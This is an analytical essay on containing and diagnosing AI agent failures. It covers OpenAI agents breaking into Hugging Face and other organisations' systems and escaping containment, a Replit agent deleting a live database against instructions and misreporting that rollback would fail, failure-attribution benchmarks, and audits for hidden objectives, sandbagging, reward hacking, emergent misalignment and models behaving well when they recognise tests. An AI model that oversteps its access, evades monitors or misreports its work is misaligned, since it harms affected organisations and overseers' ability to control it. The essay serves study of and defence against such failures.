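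OpenAI and METR also emphasize different causes. OpenAI calls the search for solutions online a primary driver of the incident. METR thinks the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they could already produce the answers but believed the scorer would reject them. OpenAI accepts that this false belief kept many agents going. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would have done little, but removing the impossible tasks or giving agents an acceptable way to stop would help under either explanation.

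Outsiders cannot yet tell whether OpenAI's fixes address the cause. METR and Redwood had six days on site, relied on often unreliable AI agents to read over a thousand very long transcripts, and did not examine the planned fixes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced a behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would reliably address it. The intrusion took about three days, but METR acknowledges that such an investigation could take weeks or months.

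OpenAI is changing how it trains models so that they recognise broken tasks, stop safely and distrust instructions from unauthorised sources. It gives no completion date. In the meantime it relies heavily on measures that limit the behaviour without removing its source. The July tests ran without the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses for the public version of ChatGPT. In an evaluation after the incident, adding them cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by more than a hundredfold.

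Under a new stop rule, responders should also pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. They should therefore stop it even if they don't know what is happening. In June, by contrast, staff allowed a test to continue because they saw no need to stop it.

The rule might still have failed on 27 June, when the alert was genuine and the responders knew which test had set it off. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) reports that, according to California's complaint against OpenAI, the company mistook the activity for part of a capability test. A responder who makes the same mistake could dismiss a real alert well within half an hour.

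OpenAI also says the monitoring it now uses, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved those monitors using what it learned from this incident, an advantage they won't have when a new kind of failure occurs.

### Pausing and restarting

After the intrusion, OpenAI paused its hacking tests and immediately stopped using its most advanced models in some research runs where they could execute code. It also paused part of its training, and was still holding back its largest planned run in late August. The company says that securing its research environment caused great cost and delay. As with the halted refund agent, deciding when to restart is harder than deciding to pause.

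On 20 September another research model gained limited internet access during training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models and resumed it on 1 October, but did not announce the restart until 23 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its defences. They found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed. It also tightened its restrictions on internet access.

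OpenAI therefore justified restarting training on the grounds that its containment had improved. It did not claim to have found out why its models look for ways around restrictions, to have trained the tendency out of them, or to have complete defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a statement in which the company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from its monitors.

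This is a reasonable standard for restarting if someone has tested it thoroughly, but here the public must rely mostly on OpenAI's account. On 22 October METR and Redwood reported several new weaknesses found in a trial review earlier in the year, including one that could have kept hundreds of agents' actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting the safeguards on its live products, but they had not verified the fixes.

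OpenAI says the pause lasted 11 days, which would mean it began on 20 September. California's complaint says it lasted five, apparently counting from the public announcement on 25 September. The length of the pause matters less for judging the restart than what OpenAI tested during it.

Whether the July failure recurred in September depends on how we describe it. If the failure was that agents broke into another company, nothing in the accounts of September suggests that it happened again. If it was that a model reached the internet from an environment meant to prevent this, it recurred about two months after OpenAI's second containment. OpenAI could truthfully report that it had fixed every known weakness from July and still face the same behaviour through a new one. I put more weight on the broader description, because a firm that counts only exact repeats will nearly always conclude that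 its repairs worked.

### Failures that came to light months later

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this only in August, so it could not have deliberately contained the failure before then. Its shutdown of research runs in July may have helped by accident.

OpenAI also discovered other incidents late. In September, SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had interacted with several government sites in unexpected ways, and that the company was still reviewing how its agents had used the internet. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) adds that OpenAI did not discover or disclose two further incidents, which it rated as critical, until months later. By late October, the company had told more than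 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company lost control of agents at least 80 times during testing and had made only 27 of the cases public. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) notes that no court has tested the allegations. OpenAI replied that it had investigated openly, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards, and that every major AI laboratory had had the same problem. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the figure of 80 without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran, or how serious most of the cases were. But if the figure is roughly right, the well-documented incidents are a minority even at a company that has published a great deal about them.

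### What a deployer could have done

Most firms that use AI cannot restore old models or change the servers as OpenAI and Anthropic did. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was in this position in July 2025. He was building an application with Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. He wrote on X that he had repeatedly told the agent to make no changes without permission.

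The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't recover the data. He tried one anyway, and it worked. If he had treated the agent's answer as a diagnosis, he might not have tried the simplest remedy available.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company had begun automatically separating customers' development databases from their live ones. The separation protects live data from the agent's destructive commands. Like the steel enclosure on the Boeing 787, it works whatever causes the failure, whereas Lemkin's instruction depended on the agent to obey it. As with the fixed check on refunds, the tendency behind the failure may remain.

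Lemkin could recover because the damage was obvious and a copy of the data existed. A rollback can restore a database, but it can't take back private information that an agent has sent to someone else, or undo a decision that a ChatGPT user made on bad advice. For such failures, how soon the harm is discovered matters more than how fast the rollback is.

These cases are a poor basis for estimating how often containment works. Companies choose which failures to describe, and they have more reason to describe one once they have a remedy to announce. Unnoticed failures don't appear at all, and a deployer that quietly switches off a disappointing agent has little reason to publish a timeline. Most of the evidence, including most of the dates when companies noticed a problem, comes from the companies whose conduct is in question.

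The Anthropic case suggests that a deployer could reduce its exposure to such failures by having access to the same model through another platform. Staying on a fixed model version protects a firm against a vendor's model update, but it would not have helped in August 2025, because the model stayed the same while the servers around it changed. Anthropic also offers Claude through Amazon and Google, and two of the three bugs did not affect those platforms. On Amazon's platform, the misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

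A retailer that could use the same model through both Anthropic's own service and Amazon's platform could have sent a sample of requests to both and compared the answers. At the peak of the misrouting, roughly a thousand graded answers from each might have been enough to show that something was wrong with Anthropic's service. The retailer would not have known the cause, but it could have moved its refund agent to Amazon's platform while Anthropic investigated.

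## How well failures can be traced from records of what a system did

Moving the refund agent to another platform would stop the losses, but someone would still have to read the traces to find out what went wrong. People read traces slowly, so METR and Redwood Research used AI agents to read the transcripts from the Hugging Face intrusion. Since 2025, researchers have been measuring how well AI models can do this task, which they call failure attribution. The model is given the trace of a failed run and has to name the component that made the run fail and the step at which it did so.

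### The right component and the right step

*Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a team of AI agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. The WebSurfer agent fetched a table at step 12, the Assistant agent compared the rankings at step 16, and the system answered "five" at step 19, when the correct answer was six. The table listed *Demon Slayer* in tenth place, but Assistant had left it out and counted the next film down instead. Assistant is therefore the responsible component, and step 16 is the decisive step.

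Agent-level accuracy is the share of failed runs in which a method identifies the right component, and step-level accuracy is the share in which it identifies the exact step. A method that picks the right component but the wrong one of its steps is counted as correct only at the agent level. Steps are also harder to guess. If four components each act five times, a random guess has a 25% chance of picking the right component and a 5% chance of picking the right step.

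In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Shaokun Zhang, Ming Yin and colleagues introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for tracing a failure to the agent and step that caused it. They collected failures from 127 systems made up of several AI agents and asked language models to trace them. The best method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%. Models named the agent more accurately when they saw the whole log at once, and the step more accurately when they read it piece by piece.

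An ordinary program often stops with an error message where it fails. An AI agent can fail silently, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out, and a bad decision may have no visible effect until many steps later. In one Who&When run, a wrong click at step 12 took the browser to an irrelevant page, and the agents spent later steps trying to recover. Someone who searched the log for the strangest step would probably blame one of the recovery attempts. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem "downstream contamination".

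### What a full trace adds

Who&When's logs record what each agent produced but not everything it received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a developer could not reliably attribute at least 21% of Who&When's 184 failures from these logs. In the film example, the log might show that WebSurfer fetched the full table, but not whether the system cut the table short before passing it to Assistant. If it did, Assistant never received the entry for *Demon Slayer*, and an engineer who tried to improve Assistant's reasoning would be fixing the wrong part. The refund agent's traces need to include the retrieved documents for the same reason.

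Chen and colleagues built a benchmark called TraceElephant to measure how much the missing information matters. They placed a relay between each AI system and the language model it used, and the relay saved every request and response. They also kept the systems in working order so that an investigator could run them again. Out of 380 runs, 220 failed:

- 85 came from Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team of agents for each task.
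- 91 came from Magentic-One, which has a fixed team under a coordinating agent called the orchestrator.
- 44 came from SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software. Here the components are functions such as planning and using tools.

Three people with at least a year's experience building and debugging such systems labelled the failures. They worked independently and marked the cases they were unsure of. They then discussed those cases until all three agreed, and finally checked samples of one another's labels.

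The main test used GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, which could open any step of the trace and had the correct answer to the task.

| What GPT-4o could use | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and system description | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Full trace (outputs, inputs and system description) | 66% | 30% |
| Full trace and replay | 67% | 33% |

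The system description includes the task, each agent's instructions and tools, and the system's code. Adding it to the outputs raised step accuracy by 2 percentage points, and adding the inputs raised it by 6, but adding both raised it by 13. A firm that saves what the model received should therefore also save the version of the system that was running. Chen and colleagues report the gain from full traces as 76%, which is correct relative to the 17% accuracy with outputs alone but could suggest that the method usually works. Even with the full trace, GPT-4o named the wrong step in about 70% of runs.

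Replay helped only a little. In this test, GPT-4o proposed up to three suspect steps and described what each should have produced. The software then reran the system up to a suspect step, changed the input to steer the agent away from the mistake, and monitored the next three steps. This identified the right step in about six more of the 220 runs, or two for each of the three systems, which is too few to be confident of the size of the gain.

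The replay was also a weak test of causation. It stopped after three steps, so it could show that the agent's behaviour improved but not that the task would have succeeded. Chen and colleagues chose this limit because many of the failures came from the system's overall design, and correcting one step might not make the run succeed. Longer replays also pick up more random variation. The refund agent is easier to replay to the end because a conversation is short and the retailer can check whether the agent grants the refund.

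Accuracy also depended on when the mistake happened. In Magentic-One's runs, the method found 52% of the decisive mistakes in the last third of the run but only 8% of those in the first third. Most of the decisive mistakes came early, when the orchestrator was planning the task and assigning work to agents.

GPT-4o's step accuracy with the full trace fell from 30% to 26% when it was not given the correct answer. The retailer will usually know the correct answer from the refund policy, but a firm investigating bad advice often won't.

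### Newer models and easier tests

Models have become much better at tracing failures since GPT-4o. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several recent models on Who&When in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, scoring its short runs (9 steps on average) separately from its long ones (29 on average). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step in 52% of the short runs, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 found it in 39% of the long ones. Claude Opus 5 was best at naming the component at fault, scoring 67% on short runs and 82% on long ones. The percentages imply that the test contained only 28 long runs, so Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 in finding the step, 39% to 36%, is a difference of one run.

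Other researchers have improved the method of reading the trace. Deng and colleagues use a model to map which earlier steps each step relied on, and then follow suspicious events back to their sources. *RECAST* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to rank the steps, using the internal activity of a separate open-weight model as it reads the trace. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues also use such internal activity to score how unusual each step looks, then pass part of the score of later steps back to the earlier steps they relied on. Their method learns from runs known to have failed, without labels showing where the failure occurred, though they used a smaller labelled set to tune it.

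| Test set | Method | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short runs | GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly (Zheng and colleagues) | 52% |
| Who&When, long runs | Claude Opus 4.8, asked directly (Zheng and colleagues) | 39% |
| Who&When, all runs | Map of dependencies, using GLM-5.2 (Deng and colleagues) | 53% |
| Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | Map of dependencies, using GLM-5.2 (Deng and colleagues) | 80% |
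| Who&When Pro, 1,251 text runs | Ranking network trained on other Who&When Pro runs (Jin and colleagues) | 91% |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | Ranking network trained on a different collection (Jin and colleagues) | 36% |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | Ranking network trained on a different collection (Jin and colleagues) | 27% |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent, inputs removed | Suspicion passed back, using an 8-billion-weight DeepSeek model (Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues) | 43% |
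| TraceElephant, Magentic-One, inputs removed | Suspicion passed back, using the same model (Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues) | 30% |

The 91% does not show progress from the 14% of 2025, because it comes from an easier test. Who&When Pro, a 2026 successor to Who&When with about 12,000 failed runs, contains errors that its makers introduced deliberately. This makes the labels more certain, but an inserted error may stand out more than one the system made by itself. Deng and colleagues found that when GLM-5.2 simply read the whole log and named a step, it was right in 18% of Who&When runs and 70% of the Who&When Pro sample.

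The ranking network had also trained on other runs from Who&When Pro. Its accuracy fell to between 27% and 36% on TraceElephant, where the failures arose naturally and came from outside the network's training data. A firm buying a tool for attributing failures should therefore ask for results on failures from its own systems. If the vendor can't provide them, the TraceElephant figures are a better guide to the tool's likely accuracy than the 91%.

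Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues removed the inputs from TraceElephant and still found the right step in 43% of Captain-Agent runs. GPT-4o had found it in 31% when given the full trace and the correct answer. The comparison is rough because Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested only half of the runs, but it suggests that a better method can make up for a less complete record. The same method might do even better with the inputs.

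Giving credit for near misses also makes attribution look better. When GLM-5.2 read each Who&When log all at once, it named a step within three of the right one in 68.5% of runs. But about two thirds of Who&When's runs have ten steps or fewer. In a ten-step run, if the right step is equally likely to be anywhere, a random guess falls within three steps of it 58% of the time.

### Whether there is one root cause

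All these scores are measured against a single correct answer for each failure, but the people who label the failures often disagree about that answer. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, TraceElephant's labellers reached 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step before they discussed their uncertain cases. After discussion, they settled on one answer for every case.

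*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) preserves the disagreement between experts about which steps caused a failure. Three hired experts independently examined 289 failed runs and marked every step that helped cause the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16.2%, and just one expert marked 56.1%. Some of the disagreement came from different ideas of what the system should have done. One expert might think an agent should have searched the web first, while another considers it reasonable to start by writing code.

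In and colleagues therefore rank the steps by how many experts marked them and score a model on how closely its ranking matches, with 1 as a perfect match. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the longer runs, where random guessing scored 0.13, and 0.79 on the shorter ones, where guessing scored 0.31. They conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are by rejecting reasonable answers. This is partly convincing, but 0.44 is far from agreement with the experts. Some of the steps that only one expert marked may also have been marked by mistake, which discussion among the experts could have corrected.

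Even the definition of the decisive step can change which step is blamed. Suppose one agent invents a fact at step 2, and a fact-checking agent approves it at step 4. Who&When defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed, which is step 2. TraceElephant defines it as the earliest point at which failure became inevitable, taking into account which component was supposed to catch the mistake. That is step 4, because the checker could still have saved the run. Both answers are useful, since the firm can improve both the agent that invented the fact and the checker that approved it.

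Accident researchers have argued about root causes for decades. Richard Cook, a doctor who studied safety in medicine and other complex systems, argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* that serious accidents need several faults at once, none sufficient alone, so naming one "root cause" is a mistake. Sidney Dekker, who studies human error in fields such as aviation, argues that investigators construct causes as much as they find them, and that the root cause is the point where they stopped looking.

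Their criticism applies strongly to failure attribution because a trace contains only what happened during the run. When the refund agent follows last year's Christmas policy, a method might correctly identify the step at which the agent retrieved the document. It could not show that nobody at the retailer was responsible for deleting old policies, or that the vendor's new model no longer took a document's date into account. The failure entered the run at the retrieval step, but the retailer's best fix may be to change something outside the run.

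Looking for causes can still be useful, even given Cook and Dekker's arguments. A firm needs to know which changes would have prevented the failure, and which of them it can make cheaply without causing new trouble. It doesn't have to decide which of several causes is the real one, so a list of plausible steps is more useful than a single step named as the cause.

### Using an attribution

A ranked list can save an investigator time even when its first entry is usually wrong. Jin and colleagues' network put the right step first in 36% of Captain-Agent runs but somewhere in its top five in 78%. (Half of these runs have 13 steps or fewer, so five random guesses would also succeed fairly often.)

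Suppose an investigator needs 30 minutes to examine a whole run, about what In and colleagues' experts spent on a long one, and two minutes to check one suggested step. If she checks only the first suggestion and examines the whole run when it is wrong, she will spend on average

2 + 0.64 × 30 ≈ 21 minutes

If she checks all five suggestions first, she will spend

5 × 2 + 0.22 × 30 ≈ 17 minutes

This assumes that she recognises the right step when she sees it and that the network does as well on her firm's failures as it did on Captain-Agent's. If both are true, the network saves nearly half of her time, but the firm still needs her to judge the suggestions and examine the runs where all five are wrong.

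A firm could be misled if it replaced the investigator with automatic attribution and counted which component was blamed most often across hundreds of failures. Random errors in attribution would partly cancel out in the count, but these methods also make systematic errors. A tool that finds late mistakes much more easily than early ones, as in the Magentic-One runs, would probably lead the firm to spend its money on the agents that act last. The firm could check for this by having a person label a random 50 of the failures and comparing that count with the automatic one.

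Imperfect attributions can still help a system improve. Deng and colleagues added their attributions to Trace2Skill, a method that turns lessons from past runs into reusable skills. Accuracy on later tasks rose by 6 to 15 percentage points over Trace2Skill alone. This gain is better evidence of practical value than a score for identifying the step that caused a failure, because it shows whether the system works better afterwards.

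Finding the faulty step does not explain why the model took it. Deng and colleagues' method found the right step in 80% of the Who&When Pro sample but put the error in the right category, such as a hallucination or a badly formed tool request, in only 41%. Even the right category only describes the mistake. In the film run, the log shows that WebSurfer's table listed *Demon Slayer* as its tenth entry and that Assistant left it out. The log does not show why, and neither would a full trace, even if it confirmed that Assistant received the whole table.

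An engineer could rerun step 16 with the films in a different order to see whether Assistant always drops the tenth entry or always drops *Demon Slayer*. She might also have an ordinary program compare the lists, which would prevent the error without explaining it. If she needs an explanation and changing the input doesn't provide one, the remaining evidence is inside the model.

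## What inspection of a model's internals can diagnose

When the Assistant agent left *Demon Slayer* out of its count, its underlying model computed thousands of numbers, called activations, for every word of the table. These activations are unlabeled, so investigators need tools to work out which patterns among them affected the answer.

### How the tools work

A probe tests whether a model's activations contain a particular piece of information. To find out whether the refund agent's model registers that a customer is ill, an investigator would collect conversations with and without a mention of illness and record the activations, h, at one layer of the network. She would then fit a set of weights, w, and a constant, b, so that the score

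w · h + b

comes out high when a customer mentions illness and low otherwise. If the probe also works on new conversations, the information is present at that layer. The model might still ignore it when deciding on refunds, so a probe can't establish a cause. It offers no repair either, but it makes a cheap alarm.

The investigator has to choose what a probe looks for, whereas a sparse autoencoder can suggest things she hadn't thought of. This is a separate network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a long list of features, using only a few of them at a time:

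h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a direction, a fixed pattern across the activations, and each f is the strength of that pattern for the current word. Nearly all the strengths are zero. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts in which it is strongest, so the name is an interpretation and may be wrong. An investigator can use the autoencoder to list possible causes of a failure, but she still has to test them.

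Steering is the usual test. The investigator adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αd

If a positive α makes a sound model misbehave and a negative α stops a faulty one from misbehaving, the direction influences the behaviour. Any large push disturbs a model, so careful experimenters also test random directions of the same size. A firm could leave the negative push in place as a stopgap, but a push that stops the refund agent from giving way to sick customers may also make its replies less sympathetic.

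Circuit tracing follows a computation from one feature to the next. Lindsey and colleagues used it to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The investigator calculates how much each feature contributed to later ones and discards weak links until the diagram is simple enough to read. She can then suppress a feature and check whether the answer changes as the diagram implies it should. This locates a mechanism more precisely than a list of features does and shows an engineer where to intervene. However, each diagram covers only one input, and reading it takes skilled manual work.

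Model diffing compares a model before and after training by running both versions on the same conversations and listing the features whose strength changed most. If the refund agent's trouble began with an update, the vendor could use this method to narrow millions of features to a few hundred candidates. The vendor would need both sets of weights, and must then test the candidates by steering, because the largest change may not be the harmful one.

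### Finding a fault that nobody has described

Researchers test these tools by hiding a fault in a model and asking someone to find it. In the Anthropic exercise that Amodei described, published in March 2025, four teams looked for an objective that colleagues had trained into a model. The model had learned to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

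The answer could also be found without looking inside the model. Sam Marks, who led the exercise, later wrote that searching the training data by meaning had proved a good alternative to sparse autoencoders. He took this as evidence that interpretability beats simpler methods less often than people had assumed. The refund agent's vendor could search its own training data for examples of leniency towards sick customers. Taylor and colleagues ran another exercise in which access mattered more, because querying the models was not enough to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

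People can't play such a game twice, because they know the answer after the first round, so Anthropic built AI agents to take their place. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) reports that an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. The agent tended to fixate on its early ideas, but the success rate rose to 42% when Anthropic ran many copies and pooled their findings. Both the interpretability tools and the search of training data were key to winning.

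In one demonstration, the agent combined the tools. It used interpretability to hypothesize that a model recommended bottled water too often. To test this, it asked the model for advice about a trip to Switzerland, and the model recommended packing bottled water.

Another of Anthropic's agents, which held hundreds of test conversations in parallel, found 7 of 10 implanted behaviours, though a person had to review its many transcripts. These figures may be optimistic because Anthropic had developed the investigator on the same hidden-objective model that it used for the test.

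Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test from 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using a milder method for half and a stricter one for the rest.

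The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model under test, and the researchers gave it one extra tool at a time. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
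| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Completing an answer whose opening words are fixed, with prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
| Summaries from an automated auditor called Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work without looking inside the model. Tools that read or changed the activations helped mainly with models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing, raising their average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stricter training, these tools lowered the rate by 3 to 4 percentage points. The hardest models had learned from conversations and had the stricter training. For them, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, a difference that could easily be luck.

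Honesty steering did harm because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated those. Even good evidence didn't always help. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder gave a strong clue, a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour.

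A better investigator might have followed the clue, so the results may understate what the tools can do when experts use them. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that faults implanted by brief, narrow training may be easier to find than those that emerge diffusely. It is unclear which effect is larger. For now, a firm that can run only one kind of audit should start with a wide variety of prompts.

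### A cause found and a model repaired

OpenAI's work on "emergent misalignment" is the best public example of researchers tracing a failure to a cause inside a large model. Betley and colleagues had found that further training on insecure code made GPT-4o give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on wrong car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

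To find the cause, they ran the original and retrained models on 44 test questions and used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the models' activations. They picked the 1,000 features whose activation had increased most, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that affected its behaviour most. The feature with the largest effect was most active in quotations from morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the retrained models suppressed such answers.

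Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters from its original training text, including villains. Further training on bad advice strengthens a villain character, because a villain would give bad advice, and the villain's other habits get stronger too. This would explain why such narrow training changes the model's behavior so widely.

Steering showed that the feature had a causal influence, but it did not fix the model without side effects. The researchers chose the strongest steering that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent, and a 10% rate would be far too high for a customer-service agent.

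Further training worked better. After 35 training steps on secure code, with four examples in each, the share of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%, a single ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, brought it down to 0.5%. This mostly stopped the misbehaviour from spreading but removed less of the original fault, as that model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code.

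Even without the persona feature, an engineer who knew only that the trouble had followed training on insecure code could have tried this repair by training the model on secure code and testing it again. The feature was more useful as an early warning. In training sets of 6,000 examples, it became noticeably more active when only 300 were bad, while the misalignment test still scored zero. The test showed misalignment with 1,500 bad examples of health advice, or 4,500 of code. A developer monitoring the feature would have had reason to inspect the data earlier.

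Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case. They already knew what the misbehaviour looked like, could readily reproduce it, and were comparing a model before and after brief training. A vendor investigating complaints about an update might have none of these advantages.

The finding has held up outside OpenAI. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned models to nearly normal rates. A search of a million web documents for text related to the features found recurring stories about villains and domination.

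A feature found in an already misaligned model might be a symptom of the misalignment rather than its cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting the persona direction before any misaligned model exists and comparing its effects with those of random directions. The mechanism isn't settled, though. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) leaves open whether the shift towards harmful characters can happen without a wider breakdown in the model's ability to keep characters distinct.

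In some of OpenAI's experiments, written reasoning provided a clue that was easier to obtain than evidence from a model's internals. After researchers rewarded reasoning models for bad answers, the models' chains of thought sometimes included references to a "bad boy persona." This kind of evidence may become less useful, since OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, is harder to monitor.

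### Where sparse autoencoders fell short

In March 2025, three months before OpenAI's paper, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported disappointing results with the same kind of tool. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders could help with a practical task, detecting that a user intends harm. They made the task harder by adding jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training.

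They trained their detectors on about 4,000 prompts given to Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model, and tested them on 3,850 more from other sources, with unfamiliar jailbreaks. Given one harmful and one harmless prompt from the new set, an ordinary probe scored the harmful one higher about 99.9% of the time. Detectors that used only one or a few of the autoencoder's features did worse. The team had expected them to do better, because a detector built from a few clear concepts seemed less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

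The autoencoder helped diagnose a fault in the data. Only the harmless prompts included questions, so a feature that responds to question marks was among those that best separated harmful from harmless prompts. A detector trained on that data could have learned to rely on punctuation.

Simpler methods can find such faults too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results without sparse autoencoders when they looked for poor-quality data and misleading patterns. They write in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that promising early results repeatedly "tricked" them until they compared the autoencoders with a strong alternative. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built an artificial test with known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

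Marks argues that even a perfect autoencoder might lose to an ordinary probe on a task with plenty of labelled examples, so the DeepMind experiment doesn't show much about autoencoders in particular. He expects interpretability to be most useful when nobody can collect examples that isolate the cause. For instance, it may be hard to find cases that separate a model that states its own beliefs from one that repeats the beliefs of the person it is talking to. The refund agent is easier to study because paired conversations can isolate the effect of illness.

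The OpenAI and DeepMind results are compatible, because Wang and colleagues used features to find possible causes of a puzzling failure, while Smith and colleagues used them to detect something they had already defined. Diagnosis requires possible causes to investigate, and Smith and colleagues still thought autoencoders were promising for exploring mysterious failures. But the 9% figure is a reason not to treat the absence of a suspicious feature as evidence that a model is sound.

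By late 2025 the DeepMind team had largely given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with the team's Neel Nanda, summarised him as thinking that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing a measurable task and trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing, steering and reading the chain of thought.

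The main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The model's rate of misbehaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0% because it had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted from the model's activations a direction associated with recognising tests, the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda (2025) stresses in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that this simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

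*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that researchers who judge their work by a score will end up with whatever raises it, whether or not anyone understands the model better. A firm mostly cares about the score, since it wants fewer wrong refunds. But Sonnet 4.5's score of 0% was excellent for a bad reason, and a firm that relied on it would have expected better behaviour than it would get.

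### Reading what a model might say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, an interpretability tool. It translates a model's activations into words the model is disposed to output at some point, even if it never does.

The lens starts from the effect of a small change in the activations. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate how such a change would alter the activations at the network's last layer, for the current word and later ones, and average the result over a thousand prompts:

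J = average of ∂h(last layer) / ∂h(layer ℓ)

The averaging removes effects peculiar to one prompt. To read an activation h, they multiply it by J and apply the model's usual final step, U, which turns activations into a score for every word or part of a word in its vocabulary:

scores = softmax(U · norm(Jh))

Here "norm" rescales the numbers and "softmax" turns them into probabilities. The top-ranked words describe what the model is processing at that point.

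Gurnee and colleagues tried the lens on models trained to misbehave. It showed "reward" and "bias" in a model that had learned to get high scores from a flawed scoring system, and "secretly" and "trick" in one disposed to write malicious code. In some tests it also showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model recognised it was being tested. Removing these patterns could bring out malicious behaviour that the model otherwise concealed.

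The researchers also based a repair on their account of how the model works. If a model reasons using things it might say, then changing what it would say about a situation should change how it behaves there. They trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved in uninterrupted conversations, which they had not trained it on. When they removed the patterns the training had added, most of the improvement disappeared.

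This comes closer than OpenAI's retraining did to a repair based on an explanation of the fault. The researchers used their theory of the mechanism to choose an unusual repair, predicted its effect, and checked that it worked for the reason they had given. But they were testing their own theory, and the repair changed a broad disposition. Nobody has shown that the method could stop an agent from paying refunds after day 30 without changing its other behaviour.

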